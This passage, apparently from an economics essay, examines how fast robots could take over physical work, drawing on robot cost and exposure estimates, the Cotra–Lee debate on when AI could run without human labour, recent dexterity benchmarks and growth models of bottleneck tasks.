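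Makers have sold few full-size humanoids. On 21 October 2026, Elon Musk told investors that Tesla had begun early production of its Optimus humanoid in Fremont, California, on a line designed to build a million robots a year. Palihapitiya calculates that such a line would take less than three days to match all makers' combined 2025 sales of full-size humanoids, which puts those sales below about 8,200. Early production is weak evidence of when the line will reach its designed rate, and Musk's missed forecast of a million robotaxis by 2020 is a reason for caution.

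Robot software is improving much faster than the number of robots is growing. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks AI systems' performance on robot-control benchmarks. On five of these, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. The top two systems are now large language models, ahead of every program designed specifically for robots. Playground, which evaluates robot software for developers, still finds that robots are slow and that most tasks on real robots are unsolved.

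Playground projects that, if the recent pace continues, the best system will finish 90% of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year, taking minutes and costing about $12 for each task. At that price, the robot would be cheaper than a worker who costs $30 an hour only for tasks that take the worker more than 24 minutes.

### Anthropic's robot exposure index

Anthropic's index, published on 30 September 2026, covers about 19,000 tasks in roughly 900 US occupations and weights them by working time and employment. It defines a robot as an autonomous physical machine that senses and acts. InternetUA's *Роботи вже здатні виконувати три чверті фізичної роботи у США* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the study, explains that an automated car wash counts as a robot, but a surgical system that a doctor fully controls does not.

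The study assesses whether a robot could do each task in three settings, from easiest to hardest: a space designed for robots, such as an assembly line; a fairly orderly place where people also work, such as a warehouse; and an unpredictable place, such as a street. According to *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (Choi, 2026), a Korean report on the index, physical tasks take up 46% of American working time, and robots can do 74% of that work in at least one setting, which comes to 34% of all working time.

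About two thirds of that 34% is in spaces built for robots, according to Palihapitiya. The rest is about 11% of working time, or a quarter of physical work. The larger figure is often the relevant one for production, because a company can design a new factory around its robots, though not a mountainside, a flooded basement or an old power line.

Drivers and warehouse workers are highly exposed to today's robots, but nurses and general repair workers are not, because robots can do little of their work even in highly controlled places. Anthropic estimates that robots and language models together could affect tasks that make up about 80% of working time. Much of the rest requires physical skills that robots lack or involves dealing with people.

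Anthropic estimated the yearly cost of using robots to do the same amount of work as a person. *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか* (Nakamura, 2026), a Japanese article about the study, lists purchase, installation, maintenance, power and human supervision among the costs. Robots came out cheaper than people for 0.3% of working time, which is less than one hundredth of the work they could do.

Robots can already compete with human workers on cost in some occupations, including packing, where they can do 97% of the work. They are much further from competing in welding. A robot with cameras can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and inspects the result. Choi reports that automating all of these tasks would cost about five times as much as a human worker.

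A modest fall in cost would change little. If robots became 20% cheaper, they would be competitive for 0.8% of working time, and costs would have to fall by about 70% for the share to reach 10%. Robot prices have fallen by about 3% a year. At that rate, a 70% fall would take about 40 years, so the share would reach 10% in about 2066. A robot that costs five times as much as a welder would have to become 80% cheaper to match the welder's cost, which would take 53 years, until about 2079.

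These dates assume that wages and the content of jobs stay the same. If wages rose by 1% a year while robot costs fell by 3%, the same relative change would take about 30 years instead of 40. Anthropic also modelled faster progress in robotics. In its fastest scenario, costs fall up to four times as fast as before, and Palihapitiya reports that the share then reaches 10% around 2040.

Anthropic also estimates that, over the past 50 years, robots have each year become able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously could not do. About 26% of physical work is still beyond them. If they keep gaining 2% of the remainder each year, in 2076 they will still be unable to do a little under 10% of today's physical work at any price. Playground's recent results suggest that the pace may now be much faster, but they come from benchmarks.

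The 0.3% figure can also understate how useful robots are. Anthropic measured the work that people do now, so the total leaves out most of the work that machines took over long ago, such as welding the same seam on every car body. Companies have usually started with the tasks that were cheapest to automate, and robots have so far cost too much for the tasks that remain.

### An AI model as the judge

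Anthropic used its AI model, Claude, to analyse the tasks and estimate how long they take, whether robots can do them and what the robots would cost. Nakamura points out that the results are therefore estimates, not workplace measurements. In some cases Claude inferred what robots could do from examples of similar work.

An AI model can rate all 19,000 tasks using the same instructions. A person taking ten minutes per task would need more than 3,000 hours to rate them once. But a model can also repeat the same mistake thousands of times. For example, if its training data on robots came mainly from manufacturers' announcements, it might overrate robots' abilities across whole industries, and rating more tasks would not average out the error.

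Evidence from a related subject suggests that such ratings depend on the model. Mandel and D'Elia (2026), in *Productivity gains of artificial intelligence outweigh energy costs*, had GPT-5 rate how far language models could help with a set of tasks, and compared its ratings with earlier ones by GPT-4. The ratings matched on 73% of tasks. They matched on 94% of the tasks that GPT-4 had rated as not exposed, but on only 52% and 57% of tasks in the two exposed categories, which make up an estimate of exposure. Some of the changes may be corrections or reflect better technology, and rating what robots could do is a different exercise.

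A second index of robot exposure has the same weakness. In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) defined 16 robot capabilities, had a language model score how closely each relates to 52 human abilities, and combined the scores into measures for 774 occupations. Because the measures leave out cost, readiness and adoption, Sartor and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on where robots could affect work. Agreement between the two indices would only weakly confirm either, since language models learn from much of the same text.

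By Anthropic's figures, the correct share of cost-competitive work would be 0.8% instead of 0.3% if Claude had overestimated every robot's cost by a quarter. The share would reach 10% today only if the estimates were all more than three times too high. The exact figure of 0.3% is therefore doubtful, but the conclusion that robots are too expensive for most physical work is fairly robust.

Anthropic found that jobs more exposed to robots had larger declines in wages and employment over the past 50 years. This is some evidence that the index measures real exposure to robots, although trade and other changes also affected many of the same jobs.

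### Why a cheap machine can still cost too much

MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies the economics of computing, argues that cost decides what firms automate. *We lead MIT's FutureTech program on the economics of AI* (Thompson and Saccocio, 2026) describes a study of about 1,000 vision tasks in roughly 800 US occupations. At the costs of the time, the tasks worth automating accounted for only 23% of the wages paid for all the tasks studied. The later study by Li and colleagues, which covered a smaller set of tasks, put the share at about 11% for firms acting alone.

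The main reason is fixed cost. A system to spot spoiled ingredients costs about as much to build for a corner bakery as for a factory that makes 70 million loaves a year. The factory can spread the cost over its output, but the bakery would never earn it back. Thompson argues that language models lower this barrier because a firm can pay per use for a general model, although the firm still has to bear the cost of checking the model's work.

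Robots make automation more expensive again, because a company has to build, install and maintain each one, as Nakamura notes, whereas it can copy software almost for free. A robot that learned new jobs from spoken instructions would reduce the cost of programming and custom equipment, which is the best economic argument for general-purpose robots. A specialised machine will often do one job better, but a small workshop may have a dozen different jobs and too little of each to justify a dozen machines.

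### A robot that pays for itself in six weeks

Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, assumes that AGI already exists and can control robots as well as people control their own bodies. He expects a humanoid made at the volumes of the car industry to cost tens of thousands of dollars, because it uses parts similar to a car's, such as motors, batteries and sensors. Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for Optimus.

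A $30,000 robot that does the work of someone who costs $30 an hour has to work 1,000 hours to earn back its price. That takes about six weeks if the robot runs nonstop, 168 hours a week, but it is then replacing roughly four people who each work about 40 hours a week in shifts. In a workshop that opens for only 40 hours a week, it would take 25 weeks.

The table adds the costs that Binder leaves out of this calculation, one at a time. Rivière and Denain found in February 2026 that robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, so the table uses a quarter of human speed. The running time of 20 hours a day and the $130,000 price of Figure's humanoid also come from their report. The amounts for installation, supervision, repairs and power are illustrative round numbers.

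| Change (each row keeps the changes above it) | Cost at the start | Saving per hour | Time to pay back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder's robot | $30,000 | $30.00 | 6 weeks |
| It works at a quarter of human speed | $30,000 | $7.50 | 24 weeks |
| It runs 20 hours a day | $30,000 | $7.50 | 29 weeks |
| Installation costs another $30,000 | $60,000 | $7.50 | 57 weeks |
| One $30-an-hour worker supervises ten robots | $60,000 | $4.50 | 95 weeks |
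| Repairs and power cost $1 an hour | $60,000 | $3.50 | 122 weeks |
| The robot costs $130,000 | $160,000 | $3.50 | More than 6 years |

A robot that takes six years to pay for itself may well wear out first. Over a working life of five years, the robot in the first row costs about 70 cents for each hour of human work it replaces, and the one in the last row costs about $34. Published figures vary about as widely. In *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, Minevich and Chaddha (2026) argue that a market worth trillions of dollars depends on the answer.

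Speed matters more than price in this example. If the robot in the last row worked at human speed, with every other cost unchanged, it would pay for itself in 44 weeks. If it stayed slow but its price fell to $30,000, it would still take 122 weeks. Running day and night makes up for some slowness, as Rivière and Denain point out. One robot they describe folded napkins for 24 hours at about 60% of human speed, equal to more than 14 hours of human work. But this helps only if there is enough work to fill the night.

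Supervision can prevent a robot from ever paying for itself. If a robot takes four times as long as a person, and each supervisor earns the same wage and can watch only four robots, the supervisor's pay cancels the saving. A robot that takes ten times as long starts to earn back its price only if each supervisor can watch more than ten. AGI could make robots faster and handle most of the cases that now need a person. Binder's robot is therefore possible in principle, while Anthropic's estimate of 0.3% applies to the robots that companies can buy now.

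Some expensive robots are already worth buying. Rivière and Denain estimate that Stretch, the robot that unloads containers, costs between $300,000 and $500,000. If it replaced one $30-an-hour worker at a time for 20 hours a day, it would earn back its price in about 1.4 to 2.3 years, not counting installation and repairs. Its work is heavy and repetitive, its surroundings are fairly predictable, and it appears to work faster than people. Few of the tasks in Anthropic's index combine all these advantages.

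### The past price trend or mass production

Anthropic's 40-year figure extends a past trend, while Binder expects robots to become as cheap as other goods that factories make by the million. Both can be reasonable because costs often depend more on how many units companies have made than on how many years have passed. In many industries, unit costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each time total production to date doubles. Companies already install about half a million industrial robots a year, so that total takes years to double. They have made only a few thousand full-size humanoids, so a single large factory could double that total many times within a year.

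If every doubling of cumulative production cut the cost of a humanoid robot by 20%, a 70% fall would take about 5.4 doublings. Makers have produced 8,200 humanoids so far, so the total would have to grow 42-fold, to about 340,000. That is about four months of production at the full planned rate of Tesla's Fremont line. If every doubling cut the cost by only 10%, the same fall would take more than eleven doublings and over 20 million robots. Nobody knows the rate for humanoids yet, because makers have built so few.

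Mass production lowers the price of a robot more reliably than the other costs in the table. Installation varies from site to site, and supervision gets cheaper only if robots need less help. Anthropic's index includes these costs, so a 70% fall in the price of a humanoid would not necessarily bring the share of cost-competitive work to 10%. But Palihapitiya notes that the index measures cost per unit of work, so a faster robot counts as cheaper even at the same price. If AI doubled the speed of every robot, that alone would cut their cost per unit of work by up to half, and a cut of half would take more than 20 years at the past rate of price decline.

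If AGI arrived, robots could become more expensive at first. Binder expects that investors would compete for machine tools, construction workers and whatever else was needed to build robots, and that the prices of physical goods would rise until production caught up. He adds that more people would plausibly work in factories during the boom.

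## Why are the last physical tasks hard to hand over to machines?

Anthropic estimates that robots cannot yet do about a quarter of physical work at any price. This is partly because robot hands are poor, but probably more because the remaining work is rare, varied and scattered, and a machine has to get it right nearly every time with nobody there to help. Robots became much more capable during 2026, but few of the new results bear on whether they could run for years without people to rescue and repair them.

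In 2026, Cotra and Lee debated when AI would become self-sufficient, meaning able to maintain and expand its own chips, power plants and robots without people. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, and in Planned Obsolescence she wrote that it might happen within five. Lee puts the chance of it happening within twenty years below 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, or 2076, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

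Cotra and Lee argue mostly about the bodies AI would need and what the AI controlling them would have to know. They differ less about AI's mental abilities. Cotra recalled a post in which Lee said he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive skills within ten years but too few bodies to use them.

### Hands and touch

Lee doubts that any current humanoid can handle objects nearly as well as a person. Cotra suspects that their bodies are adequate but their control is poor.

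Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies developed the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, makes the best-known case against today's robot hands in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He argues that when machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text, engineers already knew how to capture and store the signals people rely on. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs. Nobody yet knows how to record, transmit or play back touch. Humanoid companies train their robots mainly on video of people's hands, and video leaves out what the hands feel.

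A human hand has about 17,000 pressure sensors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped matches, and took four times as long. Brooks also says that nobody has made jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for industry, so most robots still use two parallel jaws, a design from the 1960s. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) expects the dexterity of robots in use to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. His current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investors' money.

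The match experiment also gives some support to the other side, because the woman did light the match. She still had feeling in the rest of her hand and in her muscles, but she completed the task without her most sensitive sensors, though more slowly.

Robots soon completed chores that Brooks had cited as evidence for his view. In September 2025 his colleague Benjie Holson set fifteen challenges for humanoids in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, including using a key and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand, and wrote that general-purpose robots would need new techniques. Holson told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months*, that Physical Intelligence had completed eleven of them within about three months. The company's robots had simple grippers and no force sensors, but a wrist camera let the software judge force from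 how far a rubber finger or a slice of bread gave way. Holson had thought that spreading peanut butter and inserting a key would require a sense of force, and now says he "wildly underestimated" what cameras can do.

These demonstrations were far from reliable. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52%. The robot physically could not do two of the hardest chores, because its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange without a tool. Brooks's forecast is about robots in use, so these demonstrations don't contradict it, but they do seem to weaken his claim that vision cannot be enough.

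The clearest evidence for Cotra's view comes from Apple. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026) had a general AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, control an ordinary robot arm with a two-finger gripper and three cameras. The model had no demonstrations or ready-made grasping routines, but it succeeded in 104 of 108 trials across twelve tasks, such as nesting cups and pushing cubes into a line with a spatula. Two leading models trained specifically to control robots succeeded in 49 and 30. When the gripper could not pick up a book that lay flat, the AI first pushed it to the edge of the table.

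Bagherieh and colleagues also tested different models on the same robot. On a simulated benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 35% of the time and Opus 5.5 succeeded 83% of the time. Without depth sensing and camera calibration, Opus 5.5 still succeeded 76% of the time but needed about 50% more steps, while a weaker model fell from 52% to 11%. Much like the woman with numb fingers, a model that reasons better can evidently make up for missing senses, but it takes longer.

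Even so, robot hands account for a growing share of the remaining difficulty. In the same simulation, Opus 5.5 failed 206 times under standard instructions, and in 101 of those cases the gripper couldn't handle the object's shape or weight. A more intelligent model can't make a gripper fit into a space that is too narrow for it. Engineers can sometimes change the object instead. Lee himself suggests that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if the world's machines had bigger knobs.

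*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a set of 42 simulated and 18 real tasks, includes a useful way to tell problems with a robot's body from problems with its control. Expert human operators control the same robots remotely, and their results serve as a reference. If a person can do a job through the robot's cameras and grippers, the robot's body is good enough and only the control is lacking.

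### From 99% to 99.99%

A robot that plugs in 1,000 cables a day with 99% reliability fails ten times a day, so the factory needs someone nearby. At 99.99% it fails once every ten days, and a visiting technician may be enough. Getting from 99% to 99.99% can take longer than reaching 99%, because the remaining failures have many causes and each is rare.

Suppose that 10,000 different oddities, such as a bent pin or a strange reflection, each spoil one task in a million. Together they spoil 1% of tasks. To reach a 99.99% success rate, engineers have to deal with 9,900 of them. Common faults turn up in the first few hundred tasks, but after a million tasks a robot will still not have encountered 37% of these oddities, and it needs about 4.6 million tasks to encounter 99%. A fleet of a thousand robots could complete 4.6 million tasks in less than five days, but somebody still has to diagnose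 and fix what goes wrong.

Lee's main precedent is Waymo, Google's driverless-taxi company. He recalls that ten years ago its software handled 99% of cases correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Waymo was driving on public roads in 2009, but Holson could not buy a ride until 2024.

At the start of 2026, Waymo's taxi service was still only partly automated because it relied on people. Brooks describes a power cut that darkened traffic lights across San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's software can treat a dark light as a stop sign, but it sometimes requests confirmation from a human operator. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, the requests piled up, and stationary taxis blocked junctions. An average failure rate does not show this danger, because robots that run the same software can all get stuck at once. Waymo also pays gig workers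 about $20 to sort out a stranded car, for instance by closing a door that a passenger left open.

Brooks has been too pessimistic about driverless cars as well. In 2018 he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of destinations before 2032. By his own account, a service that looks and feels like one was running in San Francisco eight years before that date, though he hesitates to count it because people help the cars remotely.

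Cotra draws a different lesson from the same history. Cars were mechanically capable all along, so the delay came from software, and more general intelligence may shorten it for other machines. One of Brooks's stories fits this view. In November 2025 an empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past a truck outside his house while the driver was unloading a long pallet, and Brooks had to stand in its way. The car could steer well enough, but its software failed to interpret the scene. An AI that can reason about unfamiliar problems does not need to have encountered all 10,000 oddities beforehand.

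A robot can also try again. With a 96.3% success rate, as in Apple's real-world trials, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 99.995% of the time. But this works only if the robot notices each failure, breaks nothing, and does not fail again for the same reason. Noticing failure is a weak point. On one set of simulated tasks, Bagherieh and colleagues found that in almost all failed episodes the AI had stopped because it wrongly judged the task complete, though ambiguous instructions seem to have been the main cause.

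Sidewalk delivery robots are a less clear precedent. Six years before the debate, Lee visited a university where the company Starship was delivering lunches in a wheeled box at four miles an hour. It worked so well that he expected such robots everywhere soon. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, but suspects a mixture of repair costs, human help and thin profit margins. If thin margins were the main reason, the case is weaker evidence about factories, where automation may be worth far more than it is in lunch delivery.

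### Wear and repair

A human body can work for decades with food and rest. Lee contrasts it with a robot prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repair after a few days. If a motor in the elbow wears out every week and the robot has to return to the factory, few companies will want it. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that humanoids' batteries last minutes, that the robots can't recharge themselves, and that a person has to pick them up when they fall.

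Electric arms can last much longer than this. Brooks reports that a Sawyer, a factory robot made by his former company, shut down in Oregon in late 2025 after 35,236 hours of operation, or about four years of continuous use. It had no legs to balance on and no jointed fingers to wear out. Some robot bodies therefore seem able to last, though perhaps not yet the humanlike ones that would be needed in crawl spaces and on ladders.

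Robots that repair one another could tolerate frequent breakdowns. If the average robot works for 168 hours before it fails, and each repair takes eight hours of another robot's time, including making the spare parts, repairs use up about 5% of the fleet's working time. If robots last ten hours and repairs take twelve, the fleet cannot keep up. Lee accepts that an AI that needed only a thousand humanoids could keep replacing ones that broke down weekly, but he thinks a whole civilisation would need far more. However, the share of time lost to repairs does not depend on the size of the fleet, so the harder requirement is that robots can do the repairs and make the parts at all. According to Coefficient Giving, hardly anyone is studying when robots could operate at scale without human maintenance.

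The two forecasts also differ in the number of robots. Lee expects that going from one robot with all the abilities of a person to between 100 million and a billion affordable ones will take 10 to 20 years. Cotra thinks millions of bodies would be enough for an AI population of reasonable size. If makers build 10,000 humanoids in the first year and double their output every year, they will have built about ten million after ten years and 100 million after a little over thirteen. If each robot lasts only a year, the working fleet in the tenth year is about five million. Cotra's date is thus compatible with yearly doubling, provided that the first few batches are good enough to count toward those millions. Lee agrees that manufacturing growth is predictable once it has begun, but does not think it has begun with a suitable robot.

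His 10% to 20% chance of "never" comes from a deeper doubt about materials. A cut finger heals, and nobody knows how to manufacture anything that does. Aeroplanes outperform birds in many ways, but no engineer could build a machine that lands on a branch and flies as efficiently as a bird. Human hands may have a similar advantage over steel and plastic ones.

Cotra responds that AI might bypass conventional robots. A superintelligent system could direct laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks a smart enough AI would probably find a solution like this eventually, but that it could take decades. Neither can offer much evidence about this route, and it is unclear how much of Cotra's forecast depends on it.

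### Rare tasks in scattered places

Some work needs a person for only a small part of the time, but at a particular place. Lee's examples include mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables, and crawling under buildings to connect them.

The number of people needed for the remaining physical tasks depends more on the number of sites than on the amount of work. Suppose that 10,000 mines, substations and cable depots each need one hour of human work a week, which adds up to 250 full-time jobs. If every site must instead have someone on hand day and night, each needs about 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, or 42,000 people in total. This is one reason Lee thinks tens of millions of people would still be needed, while Cotra can imagine thousands.

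A site needs fewer people if repairs can be delayed. If mines kept spare machines and a few weeks' stock of ore, one repair crew could travel between many of them. An AI population that had to support only itself could also use fewer mines and products than human civilisation does, although its supply chain would still be long. And a general-purpose robot could wait at the site as a person does. Like a technician on call, it would be expensive for each hour it worked.

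Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over most of these odd jobs at around the same time, because she thinks physical work will follow the same course as desk work. Programmers first automated arithmetic and chess with separate, specialised methods. Language models then learned coding, conversation and essay writing all at about the same time, because their makers trained them on a very broad range of text. She sees driverless cars as an intermediate stage for physical work.

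Lee thinks the economics instead favour keeping a person for the last tasks. For most tasks, a simple robot bolted to the floor already does 90% of the work more cheaply than a humanoid could, and a person brings it the box of parts. As simple robots improve, the person's share shrinks to a few per cent, which leaves even less reason to build a humanoid to do it. If Lee is right, people could still be doing this work in thousands of places long after machines are capable of it.

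### What the workers know

An AI with good hands would also need to know how to do the work. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and only the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the chip plants. The textbooks would not contain the tacit knowledge of the thousands of workers who run the plants in Taiwan.

Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this work while the workers are still there, because automating it is profitable. She adds that AI may become so good at learning that it can learn an unfamiliar task by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving by trial and error.

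There is now some evidence for the second answer. Bagherieh and colleagues let their AI keep notes on its successes and failures at 42 simulated two-armed robot tasks from RoboDojo. Practice on each task raised its success rate on new layouts from 26% to 84%, with no change to the underlying model. A single attempt at each task in turn raised it to 58%, and the notes helped with tasks the AI had not yet tried. Once one robot has found the right setting, its note can also be shared with every other robot the same day, whereas a technician has to learn the setting from a colleague.

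Learning by trial is much harder in a chip plant than in a simulation. A failed attempt in a simulation takes seconds, while a mistake in a plant can ruin wafers that have been in production for weeks, and the fault may not appear until many steps later. Lee's scenario is also harsher than the one Cotra forecasts, because it removes the workers before anyone has learned from them. If AI systems work beside people for ten years, much of what those people know will end up in sensor logs and maintenance notes.

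Whether the last physical tasks are automated depends partly on incentives. Lee asked whether removing the staff would make a plant run faster or only save their wages. Clara Collier, the moderator, pointed out that America has too few people with the right training to expand chip production, and Cotra added that TSMC is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects for AI chips. In their view, automation would allow companies to build plants that a shortage of experts would otherwise prevent. Lee agreed that this would lead people to try to automate the work.

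### Moravec, Polanyi and the robots of 2026

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is easier to make machines match adults at chess or intelligence tests than to make them match a small child at seeing and moving. Physical Intelligence gives the usual explanation. Over a very long time, evolution has tuned people to handle objects, so these skills feel effortless, while calculus is new and feels hard. How hard a task feels is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to automate.

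The philosopher Michael Polanyi had made a related observation in the 1960s, that people know more than they can tell. He meant knowledge that is hard to put into words, not knowledge that nobody bothered to record, such as a machine setting. An expert violinist can describe how to play, but the description barely gets a student started. Such knowledge was a serious obstacle to automation when programmers had to write down every rule. Machine learning gets around much of this obstacle, because a person can show a robot what to do without explaining it. Brooks's objection about touch is, in effect, that video can't show some of what people know.

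Physical Intelligence concluded in December 2025 that language models alone could not acquire physical skills, because people do not post instructions on the web for moving an arm across a greasy pan. A version of its system without earlier training on robot data failed at every chore. Less than a year later, Apple's general model beat robots trained on demonstrations, without being trained on demonstrations itself. A standard illustration of Moravec's point is that a chess program needs a person to move the pieces. In one task, Apple's model moved the pieces itself, winning a game on a real board and then putting the pieces away in the right drawers.

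The newest general models may have had some physical training. Playground finds that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 control robots much better than their coding ability would predict, and believes their makers trained them specifically for it. On precision tasks, the leading systems made no measurable progress in the year to August 2026, but then their odds of outscoring a rival rose 21-fold in three months.

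Other tests from 2026 show where the difficulty remains. In the experiment described in EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026), the AI wrote the robot's programs beforehand and took no part in the trials. The company XDOF tests two-armed robots on sixteen tasks, including tying a knot and spreading out a T-shirt. Every earlier model had failed at both, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). A newer test, Robots' Last Exam, is based on real jobs such as making coffee and bubble tea, and 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) gives its first scores.

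| Test | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Apple (Bagherieh and colleagues) | Twelve tabletop tasks | 96% success, 280 seconds on average |
| Programs written in advance (EconoTimes) | Eight tasks with two arms | 92% success |
| XDOF (量子位) | Sixteen tasks with two arms | 41% success, up from 20% two months earlier |
| RoboDojo's real robots (Playground) | The hardest tasks | About 10% finished, at 30 minutes and $115 each |
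| Robots' Last Exam (新浪科技) | Tasks from real jobs | Zero for both Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra |

Robots succeed far less often at doing part of somebody's job than at picking things up on a table, although the tests differ too much for an exact comparison. They have particular trouble with contact and force. In the simulated benchmark *X2Real* (2026), robot models often scored near zero on plugging in a charger or driving a screw, even though they completed some of the steps. Humanoids at a sporting event in August broke sprint records but struggled to hammer nails, according to Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026).

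Speed is the other remaining gap. Apple's robot spent 211 of its 280 seconds waiting for the model to reason and 69 moving. Faster models would shorten the wait. Programs written in advance avoid most of it, but then no AI is available to respond when something unexpected happens.

Some failures that once looked fundamental may reflect narrow training. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), no robot model succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task, and success fell below 20% when something hid or covered the object. Models with different designs failed in the same ways, which suggests that their shared training data was the cause. Apple's general model, which did not have that training, moved obstacles aside to look for hidden objects. Coefficient Giving cites a finding by Epoch AI that the largest models for handling objects use about 1% as much computing power in training as leading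 AI models in other fields, and that data seems to be what limits them. If general models can do without most of that data, this limit may matter less than it seemed.

### What would favour each forecast

Cotra said she would move her date later if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years. The results of late 2026 make that unlikely for now. She also wants to see whether robot hands improve from year to year, how fast companies build humanoids, and whether anyone could make an excellent hand for $100 million.

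Lee would look at the number of humanoids, their cost and how easy they are to repair. A rapid rise in the number of cheap, reliable humanoids, even clumsy ones, would persuade him that he was wrong. If robots improved quickly but companies bought few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people remain essential. Cotra would not draw that conclusion as long as specialised machines kept taking over more of the work. Both could see a factory full of capable robot arms, with a few human helpers, as support for their views.

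The number of people AI depends on would be a fairer test. Cotra wants someone to map every step of AI production, from mines to data centres, and count how many workers it needs each year. Her forecast will look much better if that number falls from tens of millions to a few million within five years. Lee's account of people and robots as partners will look much better if output grows tenfold while the number of workers barely changes.

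Records from ordinary use would be more informative than benchmark scores: how many hours a robot runs before a person has to step in, how many robots one technician can look after, and whether Waymo needs fewer remote helpers per car as it expands. A mine or chip plant that ran for a year without letting its repair staff in would be especially strong evidence for Cotra. The strongest evidence for Lee's forecast would be if companies had thousands of capable robots in service by 2030 and still had to send someone to each site every few days.

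## Do a few tasks that need people hold back everything else?

If people still have to do one task in twenty, machines can multiply output many times, but only up to a limit. In the standard formula, unlimited machine work on the other nineteen could raise output several hundredfold or not at all. The result depends on how well plentiful tasks can make up for scarce ones and on whether the freed workers move to the remaining task. Economists disagree about whether tasks that need people will keep growth close to its historical rate for decades or machines will take them over too fast for them to matter much.

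### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while sectors with slow growth expand. Suppose a factory worker makes ten radios a day, a nurse makes ten home visits a day, and both earn $200 a day. A radio and a visit then each cost $20 in wages. If factories become ten times as productive and all wages rise tenfold, a radio still costs $20, but a visit costs $200, because hospitals have to match factory pay to keep their nurses. Economists call this effect Baumol's cost disease. A household that buys one visit for every radio used to spend half its money on visits and now spends 91%, so further progress in making radios will hardly affect what it can afford.

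Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied the idea to automation. As machines take over a task, it becomes cheap and its share of spending falls, so growth comes to depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

Computers are the usual example. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones, who points out that an office worker today has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but is not 100 million times as productive. The US economy kept growing at about 2% a year.

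Economists also call a task that limits output in this way a weak link. The idea owes much to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In that model, a product works only if every step succeeds. If each of twenty steps succeeds 99% of the time, the product works 82% of the time. If one step drops to 50%, that falls to 41%, and perfecting the other nineteen steps would raise it to 50%.

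Coey (2025) argues that slow growth in the whole economy is compatible with enormous change in part of it. The need for human nurses and barbers may limit total income without limiting the output of chips. For the design and production of technology, the bottlenecks that matter are the tasks within that process.

### Automating 95% of tasks

Economists often describe output from many equally important tasks with this formula:

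Y = (average of x^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is total output and x is the amount done of one task, both measured relative to today, so each starts at 1. The average is over all tasks. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, and ρ is σ rewritten in a form that suits the calculation. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so a task with a very large x adds almost nothing to the average, and the scarce tasks determine the result. When σ is 1 or more, doing an unlimited amount of a single task makes total output unlimited.

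Suppose machines do 95% of the tasks in unlimited amounts, while people do the other 5% at today's rate. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and x^ρ is 1/x. This falls to zero for the automated tasks and stays at 1 for the rest, so the average is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, and Y is 1/0.05, or 20. The arithmetic is the same for a project with twenty one-week steps, which takes one week instead of twenty if nineteen of the steps become instant.

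For other values of σ below 1, the same steps give Y = 20^(σ/(1 − σ)). As σ approaches zero, so does the exponent, and Y approaches 1. At that limit, output does not rise, just as a bicycle factory with unlimited wheels but the same number of frames makes no more bicycles.

The calculation so far assumes that workers whose tasks were automated do no other work. If they all move to the remaining 5% of tasks and are equally good at them, each of those tasks has twenty times as many people, and its x rises from 1 to 20. With σ at 0.5, the average becomes 0.05 × 1/20 = 0.0025, and Y is 400. As σ approaches zero, output depends only on the scarcest task, so it rises 20-fold.

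| Elasticity σ | Output if workers stay in their old tasks | Output if they move to the remaining 5% |
|---|---|---|
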